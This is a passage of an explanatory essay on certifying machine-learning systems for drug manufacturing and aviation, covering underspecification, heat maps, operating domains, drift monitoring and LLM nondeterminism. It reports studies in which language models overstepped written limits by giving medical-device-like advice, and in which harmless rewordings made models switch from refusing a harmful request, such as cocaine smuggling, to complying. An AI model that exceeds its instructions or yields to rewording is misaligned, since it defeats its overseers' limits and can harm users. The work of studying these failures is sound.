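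In the second V, engineers adapt the trained model to run on the equipment beside the conveyor. They may remove unused connections to make it smaller, so they have to repeat the tests and show that they have preserved its performance. After that, the ordinary rules for software and hardware apply.

All this restores a good deal of traceability, though of a different kind. An investigator can work back from a wrong verdict to the model version, the training run and the photographs. She can learn where the model came from this way, but she won't find a requirement that explains why the vial passed.

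The joint standard ED-324 takes much the same approach, and according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to input changes, and then show that the deployed system meets them.

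The FAA has already agreed a method of compliance for one network, which suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Its developer, Collins Aerospace, chose this function partly because the risk was low, since it is classified as level D and the pilot decides whether to take the advice. The network also replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so its answers could be compared with that algorithm's, whereas a crack detector has no such reference.

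### Equal scores, different behaviour

A team can follow the W carefully and still end up with a classifier that ignores cracks. Real cracked vials are scarce, so the factory might save them for a year and photograph them together on a laboratory bench, while photographing intact vials on the production line. If the bench lamp leaves a bright streak on the shoulder of the glass, the streak will appear in every picture of a cracked vial and in none of the others.

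A network trained on these pictures could learn to detect cracks, streaks or some mixture of the two. If the test set comes from the same collection, all of these networks may score equally well. On the production line, where there is no bench lamp, the streak detector would pass every cracked vial. PIC/S's strict controls on test data would not help, because they stop developers from seeing the test pictures but do not remove the lamp's effect. The check for representative data would catch the problem only if someone thought to compare the lighting.

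*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls the general problem *underspecification*. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but differ in ways that matter later. D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models identically except for the random numbers used. The models' scores barely differed on the ordinary test but spread out much more on harder material, such as pixelated pictures. Models that look for diabetic eye disease showed the same pattern on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

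This finding is more awkward than the familiar one that models take shortcuts, because the training data and the test may not determine which model the developer gets, leaving it partly to chance. If the factory retrains its classifier on the same photographs, it could replace a crack detector with a streak detector and see no change in the score.

D'Amour and colleagues' paper recommends writing down the further properties a model needs and testing for them. The factory could photograph 200 cracked vials under both lamps and require the same verdict each time. Because this requirement comes with a test, it fits into a traceability record, and the factory should repeat the test after every retraining. However, the factory will only think to add this requirement if somebody suspects that the lamp affects the verdict.

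### Heat maps as evidence

*Feature attribution* might help someone find the lamp without first suspecting it. These methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. For pictures, the software usually displays the result as a heat map, with the most influential areas in the brightest colours. PIC/S would require a record of this kind for critical uses. Bezzecchi and colleagues list heat maps among the techniques that could help meet EASA's demand for explainability.

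SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), borrows a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. Imagine that the picture has only two features, a crack and a streak, and that the classifier gives these scores for "defective":

| Features visible | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Crack only | 0.3 |
| Streak only | 0.8 |
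| Both | 0.9 |

Adding the crack to an empty picture raises the score by 0.2, and adding it after the streak raises it by 0.1. The crack's SHAP value is the average of the two, 0.15. The streak adds 0.7 if it comes first and 0.6 if second, so its value is 0.65. Together the two values account for the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. An assessor who saw these numbers would rightly refuse the classifier.

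Real pictures have thousands of pixels, so the software samples combinations instead of trying them all. It also has to fill each hidden area, perhaps with grey or a piece of another picture, and the choice affects the result.

An explanation can look sensible without being faithful to the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested for faithfulness by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, which should completely change a faithful heat map. Some methods passed, but others produced nearly the same map because they were mostly picking out edges in the picture. A crack is an edge, so a heat map from one of those methods would highlight the crack on a vial whatever the classifier had learned.

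A second paper from Adebayo and colleagues, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), studies a situation very close to the factory's. They trained models to rely on a false cue and tested whether explanations would reveal it to someone who didn't know what to look for. The methods were ineffective, especially when the cue had no obvious location, such as a blurred background. An overall difference in brightness would probably be just as hard to spot. Some attributions also pointed to a false cue that the model was not using.

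*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) also proves a mathematical limit on methods whose values add up to the model's output as described above, including SHAP. For reasonably flexible models, these methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how the model would respond if a feature changed. Some heat maps may still be useful, but an inspector usually wants to answer this kind of question, such as whether the verdict would change if the crack were not there.

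The factory can answer that question more directly by changing the feature and running the model again. It can relight the vial, or digitally erase the crack and leave the streak. Heat maps can suggest which experiments to run, and a map centred on the lamp's reflection is a good reason to stop and investigate. But without the experiment, an assessor should treat a map centred on the crack as only weak evidence that the model works as intended.

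### Models built for no single purpose

The model discussed so far was trained for one purpose. The factory's deviation drafter instead uses a general-purpose language model, which its supplier trained to handle almost any request. The factory limited it to one task with written instructions, known as a *system prompt*, which the software places before each incident record. The factory can trace its purpose for the drafter to those instructions, but it had no part in the training, which took place before that purpose existed.

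Under the Overarching Properties, the argument for innocuity has to cover a great deal, because the same model can write poetry, plan a holiday or suggest a dose of insulin, none of which the factory required. A DO-178C assessor would call nearly everything in the model extraneous, and the factory can't remove it.

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested how well instructions keep such a model within limits. US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device, but under the FDA guidance of the time, software generally lost the exemption if it gave specific directions in an emergency. The researchers gave two language models, GPT-4 and Llama-3, the FDA's criteria and told them to stay within the exemption. They then asked the models about preventive care and about emergencies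 in five fields, including cardiology and psychiatry.

Both models stayed within the limit when giving advice on preventive care. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's responses and 52 per cent of Llama-3's gave advice that would make the software a medical device. The advice was clinically appropriate, and some of it, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose, was what a bystander should do.

The models gave good medical advice, but the behaviour was still unintended, because no one was selling them as medical devices and their instructions prohibited them from behaving like one. Both models are several generations old as of December 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well current models obey. The results still show that a developer has to measure whether a model obeys a written limit, including in situations where breaking the limit looks like the kind thing to do.

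### Certifying the instructions instead

Zietsman proposes shifting the assessment to the system prompt, which people can read. A language model's output may vary from one run to the next, but its system prompt is a fixed text that an assessor can inspect much as aviation assessors inspect a requirements document. In his view, the prompt should link each of its claims to a way of checking it, and specify what evidence would be enough and when the prompt expires.

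The third demand comes from aviation's rules for software tools. If a tool's operating environment changes, its approval lapses unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. Zietsman wants the same default for instructions. For example, the deviation drafter's prompt might become invalid whenever the supplier updates the model or the factory changes its batch numbers.

Zietsman used five AI models to score 34 real instruction files against seven principles, such as whether the text defines success and limits scope. Thirty-two scored below 3.5 out of 7, and none included a condition for its own expiry. He designed the scoring system himself and acknowledges that this makes the exercise circular. But the absence of expiry conditions is a simple observation that doesn't depend much on the scoring.

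He also has a good argument for why the text deserves this attention. In ordinary development, a vague requirement is usually discovered when a programmer can't work out what to write, but nothing equivalent happens with a language model. If the factory prompts the model to "assess the impact on the batch" without defining impact, the model will still produce a fluent paragraph, and nobody may ever learn that the instruction was incomplete.

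But an excellent prompt could pass this assessment with any model behind it, including one that ignores many of its instructions. Zietsman concedes that a complete document cannot constrain what the model does when it runs. Weissman and colleagues gave their models the regulator's own criteria, and the models still went outside them. The assessment is at most partial evidence of intent, since a well-structured prompt can still ask for the wrong thing, and it does not establish correctness or innocuity.

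An assessor could confirm that the deviation drafter's prompt requires the name of every affected batch, explains how to check the list, and expires when the model changes. The factory would still have to run the drafter on real incident records, several times each, and count how often it omits an affected batch.

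## Defining the conditions of use and detecting departures from them

A test result applies to the conditions of the test. If the factory tests its vial classifier on clear glass and later switches to amber, an assessor can learn very little about the new vials from the old result. The developer therefore has to define the operating domain precisely enough that two people looking at the same vial would agree on whether it belongs.

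### Writing the domain down

Most methods start with a list of parameters and give each one a range or a set of permitted values. In February 2026, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) published a detailed version for aviation, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). It sets out the conditions of use in a table, using a format borrowed from a standard for automated road vehicles. Each row lists the values of one attribute and marks them "include" or "exclude". The system must work under every combination of included values. If an excluded value applies, operators must not use the system or must switch it off.

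For the vial classifier, a simplified table with invented values might look like this:

| Attribute | Include | Exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Glass | Clear, from supplier A or B | Amber |
| Fill level | 9.8 to 10.4 ml | Empty vials |
| Light at the vial | 900 to 1,100 lux | Daylight from an open hatch |
| Outer surface | Dry | Condensation |
| Defects to detect | Cracks, particles, fibres, bad seals | None |

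The developer assumes that any attribute missing from the table makes no difference, and Werner and colleagues want developers to check those assumptions too. The table here doesn't list the colour of the stopper, for example, so the developer should try a stopper of a different colour.

The last row differs from the rest because the factory can't refuse an unforeseen kind of defect the way it can refuse amber glass. If the glass starts shedding thin flakes, the flaked vials will arrive on the conveyor even if the table doesn't list them, and the classifier will still classify them.

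An *edge case* is unusual in one parameter, such as a vial filled to 10.4 ml, and a *corner case* is unusual in several at once, such as the same vial under a failing lamp. EASA asks developers to identify both and to say which corner cases cannot occur, so that nobody wastes effort looking for them.

Some limits also depend on one another. A high fill level might be acceptable only in bright light, because the surface of the liquid hides part of the neck. EASA allows for such dependencies, but Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their table cannot represent them. The factory would have to either permit every combination, including a high fill level in dim light, or narrow a range and exclude good vials. The table also cannot represent conditions about time, such as "not in the first ten minutes after the lamp comes on".

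### How combinations multiply

Suppose the factory divides fill level and lighting into three bands each. With two glass suppliers and five possible findings (four defects or a sound vial), there are 2 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 90 combinations. Three camera stations raise this to 270.

A crack looks different depending on its length and whether it is near the neck or in the base. If the factory distinguishes four positions and three sizes for cracks, particles and fibres, there are 36 possible findings for these defects. Bad seals occur only at the top, so they add three findings, one for each size, and sound vials add one more. Combining these 40 findings with the 54 combinations of supplier, fill, light and camera gives 2,160 cases.

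Even 30 photographs for each combination would take 63,180 defective vials. At 20 defective vials per batch of 10,000, the factory would need 3,159 batches to reach that target, and more if the defects were spread unevenly over the combinations.

Software testers often settle for covering every *pair* of values instead of every combination. Here, 120 well-chosen combinations are enough to test each finding under each lighting band, each lighting band with each supplier, and so on. This takes far fewer tests, but it could miss a fault that needs three conditions together, such as a fibre that disappears only in a very full vial under dim light.

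### The system's domain and the model's domain

EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the *operational domain* and those for the trained component the *operational design domain*. Road-vehicle engineers use the second term for the whole vehicle, so an assessor should check which meaning an applicant intends.

A system's domain can look quite different from that of a neural network inside it. Werner and colleagues applied their method to a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and recommends a manoeuvre. Its neural networks compress a table of precalculated advice that is too large for the aircraft's computer. The system's domain covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet. The network that recommends climbing or descending uses the difference in height between the two aircraft instead of altitude, and its domain for that input runs from −10,000 to 10,000 feet. That range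 follows from other limits in the domain. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet a minute and the network looks up to 60 seconds ahead, so the two aircraft can close a gap of up to 10,000 feet in that time.

The network's domain also has rows that the system's lacks, including the pilot's reaction time and the error in the GPS position. Werner and colleagues set both to zero, following earlier research for the reaction time. The table at least lets an assessor find the assumption about reaction time, which is unrealistic because every pilot takes some time to react. After the 737 MAX, an assessor should be wary of any assumption about how fast a crew responds.

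Some developers define the domain in much more detail than others. For the network that recommends turns, Werner and colleagues use 16 attributes, while an earlier EASA project used six for the same task. The shorter list omits aircraft type, so the training data could include encounters with helicopters without breaking any stated limit.

For the vial classifier, the fill level in millilitres becomes the height of a line in the picture, and lux becomes image brightness. EASA would also expect camera parameters, such as contrast and blur from vibration. The classifier's ranges can be narrower than the system's. If the classifier is reliable only above 950 lux but the production line runs at anything from 900, something else has to inspect the vials between 900 and 950 lux. Occasionally a classifier's range is wider than the system's, because training on darker and brighter pictures than the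 production line will produce can make a model steadier near its limits.

### Showing that the tests cover the domain

An assessor will want to know whether the data cover every part of the domain (*completeness*) and occur in the proportions found in use (*representativeness*). EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the domain into boxes, like the 2,160 combinations above, and counting the examples in each. Standard statistical tests can check representativeness by comparing the distribution of a measured quantity, such as brightness, in the data with its distribution in use. EASA warns that this may be too shallow for images, since nobody can list every possible background.

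These two aims conflict because a representative set of 10,000 photographs contains about 20 defective vials, too few to learn much from, while a set that is half defective no longer resembles production. The usual solution is to *stratify*, which means testing each subgroup separately, as PIC/S requires, and then weighting the results by how common each subgroup is. If the classifier catches 99 per cent of cracks and 80 per cent of particles, its sensitivity is 89.5 per cent on a test set with equal numbers of each, but 97.1 per cent in a factory where nine defects in ten are cracks and the rest are particles. However, the weights come from inspection records, so they understate the share of defects that human inspectors tend to miss.

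Extra photographs of the same vial can fill gaps in a dataset without adding much information about defects. Fifty pictures of one cracked vial under different lamps, for example, provide much more information about lighting than about cracks. PIC/S would limit this practice by barring objects used in training from the final test, unless the features being tested are independent.

EASA commissioned Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis to study these problems in a two-year project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). Their summary, *MLEAP* (Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues), lists more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. The team tried a range of academic methods and commercial tools, first on small data sets and then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech,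 spotting damage on aircraft and avoiding collisions.

No tool tested could isolate even a few of the fifteen factors. The methods helped to organise an assessment, but the results "remain fuzzy" and need expert analysis, and no single method was enough for any problem. One reason, according to the full report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), is that developers seldom know the true extent and distribution of what a data set samples, which they need to know to measure its completeness objectively. Better tools may not remove this difficulty. The factory can count how many of its 2,160 boxes are empty, but not how many boxes it left out when defining them.

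MLEAP also looked for ways to guarantee that test performance would carry over to new data. Mathematical limits on the generalisation gap were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. In the collision-avoidance task, the team tried two ways of compensating for unbalanced data, and neither clearly improved performance on unseen cases. An applicant can therefore meet every expectation about data and still depend on an expert's opinion that the data are good enough. The file should include that opinion and the reasons for it, so that another expert can challenge it.

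### Noticing that the system has left its domain

EASA wants developers to write requirements for monitoring the domain and for detecting *out-of-distribution* inputs, those unlike the data the model learned from. The simplest tool is a range check. For example, if the minimum is 900 lux and a light meter reads 870, the production line stops. This takes a few lines of ordinary code, which engineers can trace and test in the conventional way. But a range check works only for parameters that somebody listed and a sensor can measure. It will also pass a vial whose fill level and lighting are each within limits, even if nobody tested that combination.

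An *out-of-distribution detector* is meant to assess the whole input. In one common design, the software takes the network's internal summary of a picture, a list of a few hundred numbers, and measures how far it lies from the summaries of the training pictures. It flags the picture as unfamiliar if the distance exceeds a set limit. The weakness of this design is that the summary comes from a network trained to find defects. If the network has learned to ignore the tint of the glass, the detector will not flag an amber vial as unfamiliar.

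In the general test EASA describes, such a detector should give data from inside the domain a high probability of belonging to it and data from outside a low one. The test takes little work because it needs no defect labels. Someone still has to choose the outside data, and a detector that recognises amber glass and empty vials may miss the flakes that nobody expected. A detector's error rate is hard to interpret without a description of the unfamiliar inputs used to measure it.

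False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar vials and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary ones. If 10 vials in a batch of 10,000 are unfamiliar, it would catch nine or ten of them and raise about 100 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in ten would be genuine, and the employees who check them would soon expect to find nothing.

### Confidence and the "undecided" verdict

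The "undecided" verdict that PIC/S suggests helps with borderline cases, but it is much less use against unfamiliar ones, as a toy classifier makes clear. Imagine that it looks only at the length *x*, in millimetres, of the longest dark line in the picture, and computes its confidence that the vial is defective as

1 / (1 + e^(−4(x − 1)))

A 1 mm line gives 50 per cent and a 2 mm line gives 98 per cent. If the factory requires 90 per cent confidence for either verdict, the classifier can give neither for lines between roughly 0.45 and 1.55 mm. An experienced inspector would also hesitate in this range.

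If a label slips and its edge appears as a dark line 10 mm long, the classifier is practically 100 per cent confident that the vial is defective, even though its training data contained no labels. Throwing away a sound vial does little harm, but amber glass can lead the classifier to pass a cracked one. If the tint hides the crack completely, *x* is zero and the classifier is 98 per cent confident that the vial is sound. Many real networks can fail in the same way, because the score behind the confidence keeps rising as an input moves further in a direction that the network associates with one of its answers. Confidence measures how far an input is from the boundary between the known answers, and an input can be far from that boundary while also being far from everything in the training data.

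Abstaining also complicates the pass marks. Suppose the classifier is given 100 vials containing glass particles, and it rejects 38, accepts two and returns "undecided" on 60. Its sensitivity is 95 per cent on the 40 vials it classified, but it caught only 38 of the 100. That may be acceptable if people inspect the other 60 carefully. The manufacturer should limit both errors and the share of undecided verdicts in each subgroup. Otherwise, a model could pass by returning "undecided" on every difficult vial.

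Belkacem and colleagues mention a more rigorous alternative, *conformal prediction*, among the analyses that can supplement a test. The developer runs the model on, say, 999 fresh labelled vials and records how far its confidence in each correct answer fell short of 100 per cent. Sorting these shortfalls from smallest to largest, the developer takes the 990th as the cut-off. For each new vial, the system returns every answer whose shortfall is no greater than the cut-off. If both "sound" and "defective" qualify, or neither does, the vial goes to a person. The set of answers will include the correct one at least 99 per cent of the time on average, whatever the model's faults.

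That is an unusually strong guarantee for a neural network. But it depends on new vials coming from the same source as the 999, so it no longer applies when the system is used outside its domain. It is also an average, so performance on particles could be far worse than 99 per cent if particles are rare.

### Slow changes

Some departures cannot be detected from a single picture. As a lamp ages, the light might fall from 1,000 lux to 910, and every photograph would still pass the range check. A *drift measure* compares a week's inputs with the test data. A common one is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 10 per cent of the test pictures were taken below 950 lux and 60 per cent of this week's were, the gap is at least 0.5, and someone should check the lamp.

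Werner and colleagues add a column to the component's table for the expected distribution of each parameter, so that a monitor can compare observed values against it. In their example, the column is blank for every parameter that varies, because developers can fill it in only after collecting the data.

A model can get worse without any input drift that the monitor measures, and drift does not prove that the model has got worse. PIC/S would therefore have manufacturers monitor performance too, and gives deteriorating lighting as an example of a problem this might catch. This requires people to keep inspecting a sample of vials themselves. The sample should include vials that the classifier accepted, because any cracks it missed would be among those.

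### Whether free text can have an operating domain

The deviation drafter's domain so far is "records of temperature deviations, in English, from this site". Software can check the language, the site and the length, but these checks give almost no information about what happened in the cold store. Developers can tighten such a domain in several ways.

Restricting the task is the easiest way to limit how an AI system is used. This controls what the factory asks the system to do, but the records it receives may still contain information outside that task. For example, a record filed as a temperature deviation may mention halfway through that someone also found a torn filter.

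A closed form restricts the input much more. Employees choose the product and the batches from menus and enter the highest temperature and the duration as numbers. The domain then has parameters and ranges like the classifier's, and ordinary code can enforce them. But deviation records exist partly to capture what nobody anticipated, so the form will need an "other" box, where employees can again enter free text. If the factory can reduce every incident to menus and numbers, it may not need a language model, since a conventional program could fill in a template.

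An *intent filter* is a second model that reads each record and rejects any that fall outside the system's intended subject. It would reject a request for a holiday itinerary, but probably not the packaging-site reports that misled the risk-rating tool in Pharmaceutical Online's case, because those were genuine deviation reports, correctly filed. The filter is also a trained model that reads free text, so its developer has the same problem of defining its domain and detecting inputs outside it.

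Developers can also have the system retrieve passages from approved procedures and instruct the model to rely on them. This bounds the source material for the answer rather than the input. The factory can list the documents, control changes to them and check a draft against the passages it cites. But the search depends on how the employee worded the record. If the employee wrote "fridge", the search may miss the procedure for "cold storage units".

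All of these, apart from a form with no free text, are open to the objection that a small change of wording can produce a record outside the set that was listed and tested. If a record has ten phrases and an employee could word each in three ways, there are 59,049 versions of the same incident, and 500 test records would cover less than 1 per cent of them. Images vary endlessly too, but many of their parameters are continuous, so a classifier that works at 900 and 1,100 lux will probably work at 1,000. Two sentences have no comparable midpoint. "The door was not closed" and "the door was now closed" differ by one letter and mean opposite things, while two employees can describe the same open door without sharing a word. A developer can measure how much a model's drafts change with the wording, and the results may be reassuring, but the list of tested records would still not define the limits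 of the conditions of use.

A developer can instead define the domain by the source of the text, in this case incident records that this site's staff write on the current form. The factory can test the drafter on a random sample of last year's records and claim a failure rate for records of that kind. This is a legitimate way to define the domain, and for many uses it may be the only one available. The failure rate applies to the records as a whole, not to any particular record, and the claim weakens when the population of records changes, for instance when the factory hires a night shift who write in abbreviations.

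Monitoring that population is harder than monitoring a lamp. In MLEAP's experiments, the methods for judging data gave useful results on tables and images but not on numerical summaries of speech, and the final report rates transcription as much less well covered than classification. Written records avoid the problems of accents and background noise, but no instrument can measure what they mean. The factory would need someone who knows the site to keep reading a sample of new records alongside their drafts and judge whether the records still resemble the ones it tested.

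## Repeatable outputs and the exclusion of probabilistic models

The deviation drafter could write a different draft each time it read the same incident record, even if every new record resembled the ones the factory had tested it on. Draft Annex 22 would keep it out of critical work for that reason alone. PIC/S limits the annex to models that, "when given identical inputs, provide identical outputs", and adds that manufacturers should not use other models in critical applications. On that basis, the next paragraph of the draft excludes generative AI and large language models by name.

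PIC/S gives no separate reason for excluding language models. The other rule it could be relying on bars models that keep learning during use, which most language models don't do. The exclusion therefore depends mainly on the claim that language models give variable answers, and engineers can now remove much of that variation.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the token's probability is

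e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Suppose the drafter is about to state how serious a deviation was, and scores "minor" at 2, "major" at 1 and "critical" at 0. At a temperature of 1, it writes "minor" 67 per cent of the time, "major" 24 per cent and "critical" 9 per cent. At 0.5, "minor" rises to 87 per cent. At zero the formula is undefined, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

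Language models often aren't repeatable even at temperature zero, because the scores vary slightly between runs. Computers store these scores with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

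The order can depend on what other customers are doing, because a server processes many requests together in a group called a *batch* (not a manufacturing batch). *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a sum of four numbers. If a request is alone on the server, two processors each add one pair of numbers, and the server then adds the two results. If the request arrives with three others, there is enough work to keep the processors busy without splitting the sum, so a single processor adds all four numbers in sequence. The two results may differ in their last digits.

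Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) argues that identical requests get different answers at temperature zero mainly because the other requests the server is handling vary. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. The article notes that a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get exactly the same result. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would also return the same answers. But a customer controls only her own request, so the effect of other people's requests looks random to her.

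*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) notes that a supplier who hosts a model can alter its parameters, hidden instructions or safety filters on the supplier's own schedule. The factory is then using a different system, so strictly speaking this is a separate problem from probabilistic output. It may damage the evidence more, because although the factory can measure random variation in an afternoon by running each record 20 times, an unannounced change may make the whole measurement out of date.

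### Making a language model repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with answers of 1,000 tokens each. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Once two answers differ by one token, the model continues each from a different text, so later tokens can differ too.

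No reader would mind that particular difference. In a deviation report, the near-tie might be between "minor" and "major".

The lab then replaced the routines that do the additions with *batch-invariant* ones, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever else the server is processing. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The experiment used only one question and one model, but it supports He's explanation well, because removing the suspected cause removed the variation.

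Repeatability makes the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the lab's server took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers normally, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement. On a shared server, one customer's request for repeatable answers can slow down everyone else. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), throughput on a server handling 11 requests fell by 56 per cent when one of them needed a repeatable answer.

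Zhao and colleagues measured performance losses of up to 74 per cent with batch-invariant routines and looked for a faster method. Their system processes each prompt separately. While generating the answers, it pads the group of requests to a fixed size so that the server always divides the work the same way. One step of generating answers took 19.4 milliseconds on an ordinary server, 32.6 with padding and 88.4 with batch-invariant routines. *EigenAI* (2026) describes custom routines for one generation of chips and reports that answers took about 1.8 per cent longer. The experiments used different models and equipment, so the figures don't show which method is best.

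None of these drawbacks would matter much to the factory, which might write a few deviation reports a day. It could run an open model on its own computer and process one record at a time, so no other requests would affect the arithmetic.

Whether a "deterministic mode" really is deterministic is another matter. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the modes offered by vLLM and SGLang, two programs that many companies use to run language models. They varied four things that should not affect the answer:

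- which other requests the server was processing;
- how it divided up a long prompt;
- whether it read a passage as part of the prompt or had written it itself;
- whether it reused stored results from an earlier request.

They then checked whether the model's scores were identical to the last bit.

Qin and colleagues tested four configurations. With Llama3.1-8B, three of them passed every comparison, but with Gemma3-4B, all four had mismatches in every kind of test. When the researchers divided the prompt differently, neither of vLLM's two configurations matched in any of 90 comparisons. Qin and colleagues don't necessarily regard these results as bugs, and a mismatch in the last bit of a score often won't change any words in the answer. But an assessor shouldn't accept the name of a setting as evidence of repeatability. The manufacturer needs to test the setting with the exact model, software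 and chips that the factory will use, and again if any of them changes, because Zhao and colleagues don't promise the same answers across different hardware or software versions.

Qin and colleagues also built their own system, whose outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They formally define a system as deterministic if the same prompt always leads to the same scores and tokens, given a fixed model, a fixed configuration and the same starting state for the random draw. Software usually generates its "random" numbers from a starting number called a *seed*, so fixing the seed makes the draw repeatable. Under this definition, even a model at a high temperature can be deterministic.

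PIC/S doesn't define "identical inputs". If the random seed counts as an input, many language models already meet the determinism clause, or would with reproducible arithmetic. The factory could fix the seed to meet the clause if it doesn't count. Language models would still be barred because the next paragraph excludes them by name, but the stated reason for barring them would no longer apply.

### Repeatable, predictable and correct

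Fixing the seed doesn't improve the drafter. At a temperature of 1, the model could write many different drafts from one record, and the seed selects one of them. If an employee adds a comma to the record, the same seed may produce quite a different draft. The range of possible drafts is as wide as before, but running the same record twice no longer reveals it. A careful tester would therefore still try several seeds before fixing one.

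The determinism clause requires repeatability as a sign of two more important properties. A system is *predictable* if people can judge from the cases they have tested how it will behave on similar ones, and *correct* if its output meets the requirements. A program that added up the brightness values of all the pixels in a photograph of a vial and rejected the vial if the total was odd would be perfectly repeatable and would satisfy the clause. But the smallest change to one pixel's brightness would reverse the verdict, so past verdicts would be no guide to the next one, and the verdict would have nothing to do with whether the vial was cracked.

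Boeing's MCAS software was wrong even though it was repeatable and predictable. Anyone who had read its specification could have worked out that a false sensor reading would make it push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Qin and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a system can satisfy their definition while producing the wrong tokens. Conversely, if the deviation drafter writes 20 different drafts of one incident and each names every affected batch, all 20 may be correct.

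### When only the wording changes

Employees will seldom send the drafter exactly the same record twice, but they will often describe similar incidents in different words. How much the wording matters is an empirical question. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, states that slight changes in the wording of a harmful request make "leading" models switch between refusal and compliance "at rates of 5–20 percent".

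The figure comes from an experiment by Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Benchmarks*, which Perl co-wrote. They took 160 dangerous requests from a published safety test, ten in each of 16 categories, and put each request in 20 forms. They changed the text around the request but not its meaning, using, for example, a different polite opening, capital letters in the word "task", or a vertical bar in place of a colon. They gave all the versions to 11 open models, which produced 35,200 responses. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 1, where 1 meant a proper refusal.

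For each model, they calculated an average safety score for each of the 20 forms. In most models, the gap between the best and worst forms was at least 5 per cent, and in Mixtral 8x7B it reached 20 per cent. In one example, Qwen2-7B refused to explain how to smuggle cocaine, but gave an outline when the instruction around the request was slightly different.

Levy and Perl's word "rates" doesn't quite fit this result. It suggests the share of requests on which a model's answer changed, but the figure is a range of average scores. The two are related, because no single request can move the average by more than its own share. If the average differs by 20 points between two forms, at least a fifth of the requests must have received different scores. The share may be higher, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. However, the range compares the most and least favourable of 20 forms,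 so two forms picked at random would usually have closer averages.

The variation between forms is probably greater than chance would produce. In the typical model, 11 of the 45 pairs the researchers compared differed significantly, and chance alone would account for about two.

The models also weren't "leading" ones. The largest had 70 billion parameters, and all of them are well behind the best models of December 2026. The experiment shows that harmless changes to a prompt can alter a model's behaviour, but the factory can't apply the experiment's percentages to its own system, especially for a task as different as drafting deviation reports.

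The factory could run its own version of the experiment by asking five employees to describe the same cold-store incident, giving each record to the drafter, and requiring the same list of affected batches each time. An assessor would learn more about predictability from this than from running one record five times. Repeatable output would help, because any difference between the drafts would then come from the records.

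### The case for the clause, and the case against

Repeatability is most useful to people who have to investigate a failure. Suppose the drafter leaves an affected batch out of a report, and the factory discovers this a month later. An investigator runs the record again and gets a good draft. She can't tell whether somebody has fixed the fault or it will come back. With repeatable output, she could reproduce the bad draft, change one thing at a time until the batch reappeared, and keep the record as a test for later versions. Qin and colleagues point out that if the output depends on the load on a shared server, even its operator may be unable to reproduce it.

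Repeatability also reduces the number of test runs needed. If the drafter omits a batch in one out of 20 drafts of a particular record, a single run has a 95 per cent chance of missing the problem, and even 20 runs have a 36 per cent chance. With repeatable output, one run shows what the drafter will do with that record, as long as nothing else changes.

Critics of the clause reply that drug manufacturers already know how to deal with variation. Ulrich Köllisch, a consultant interviewed in Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP*, accepts that testers can't compare a probabilistic model's output with a single expected answer, but points out that the same is true of processes such as visual inspection, which manufacturers validate statistically. Drapeau adds that laboratory tests using living cells vary by nature, and that employees vary too. Instead of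 requiring employees to be deterministic, manufacturers train them, check their performance and make a named person responsible for the decision.

Visual inspection is a useful example because the vial classifier would take it over. Suppose human inspectors miss 3 per cent of cracked vials. A repeatable classifier that misses 2 per cent could meet PIC/S's requirement to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A classifier that misses 1 per cent would be excluded if it missed different vials on different runs. That variation might even be an advantage, because checking a vial a second time could catch a crack missed the first time, whereas a repeatable classifier will make the same mistake whenever it gets the same picture.

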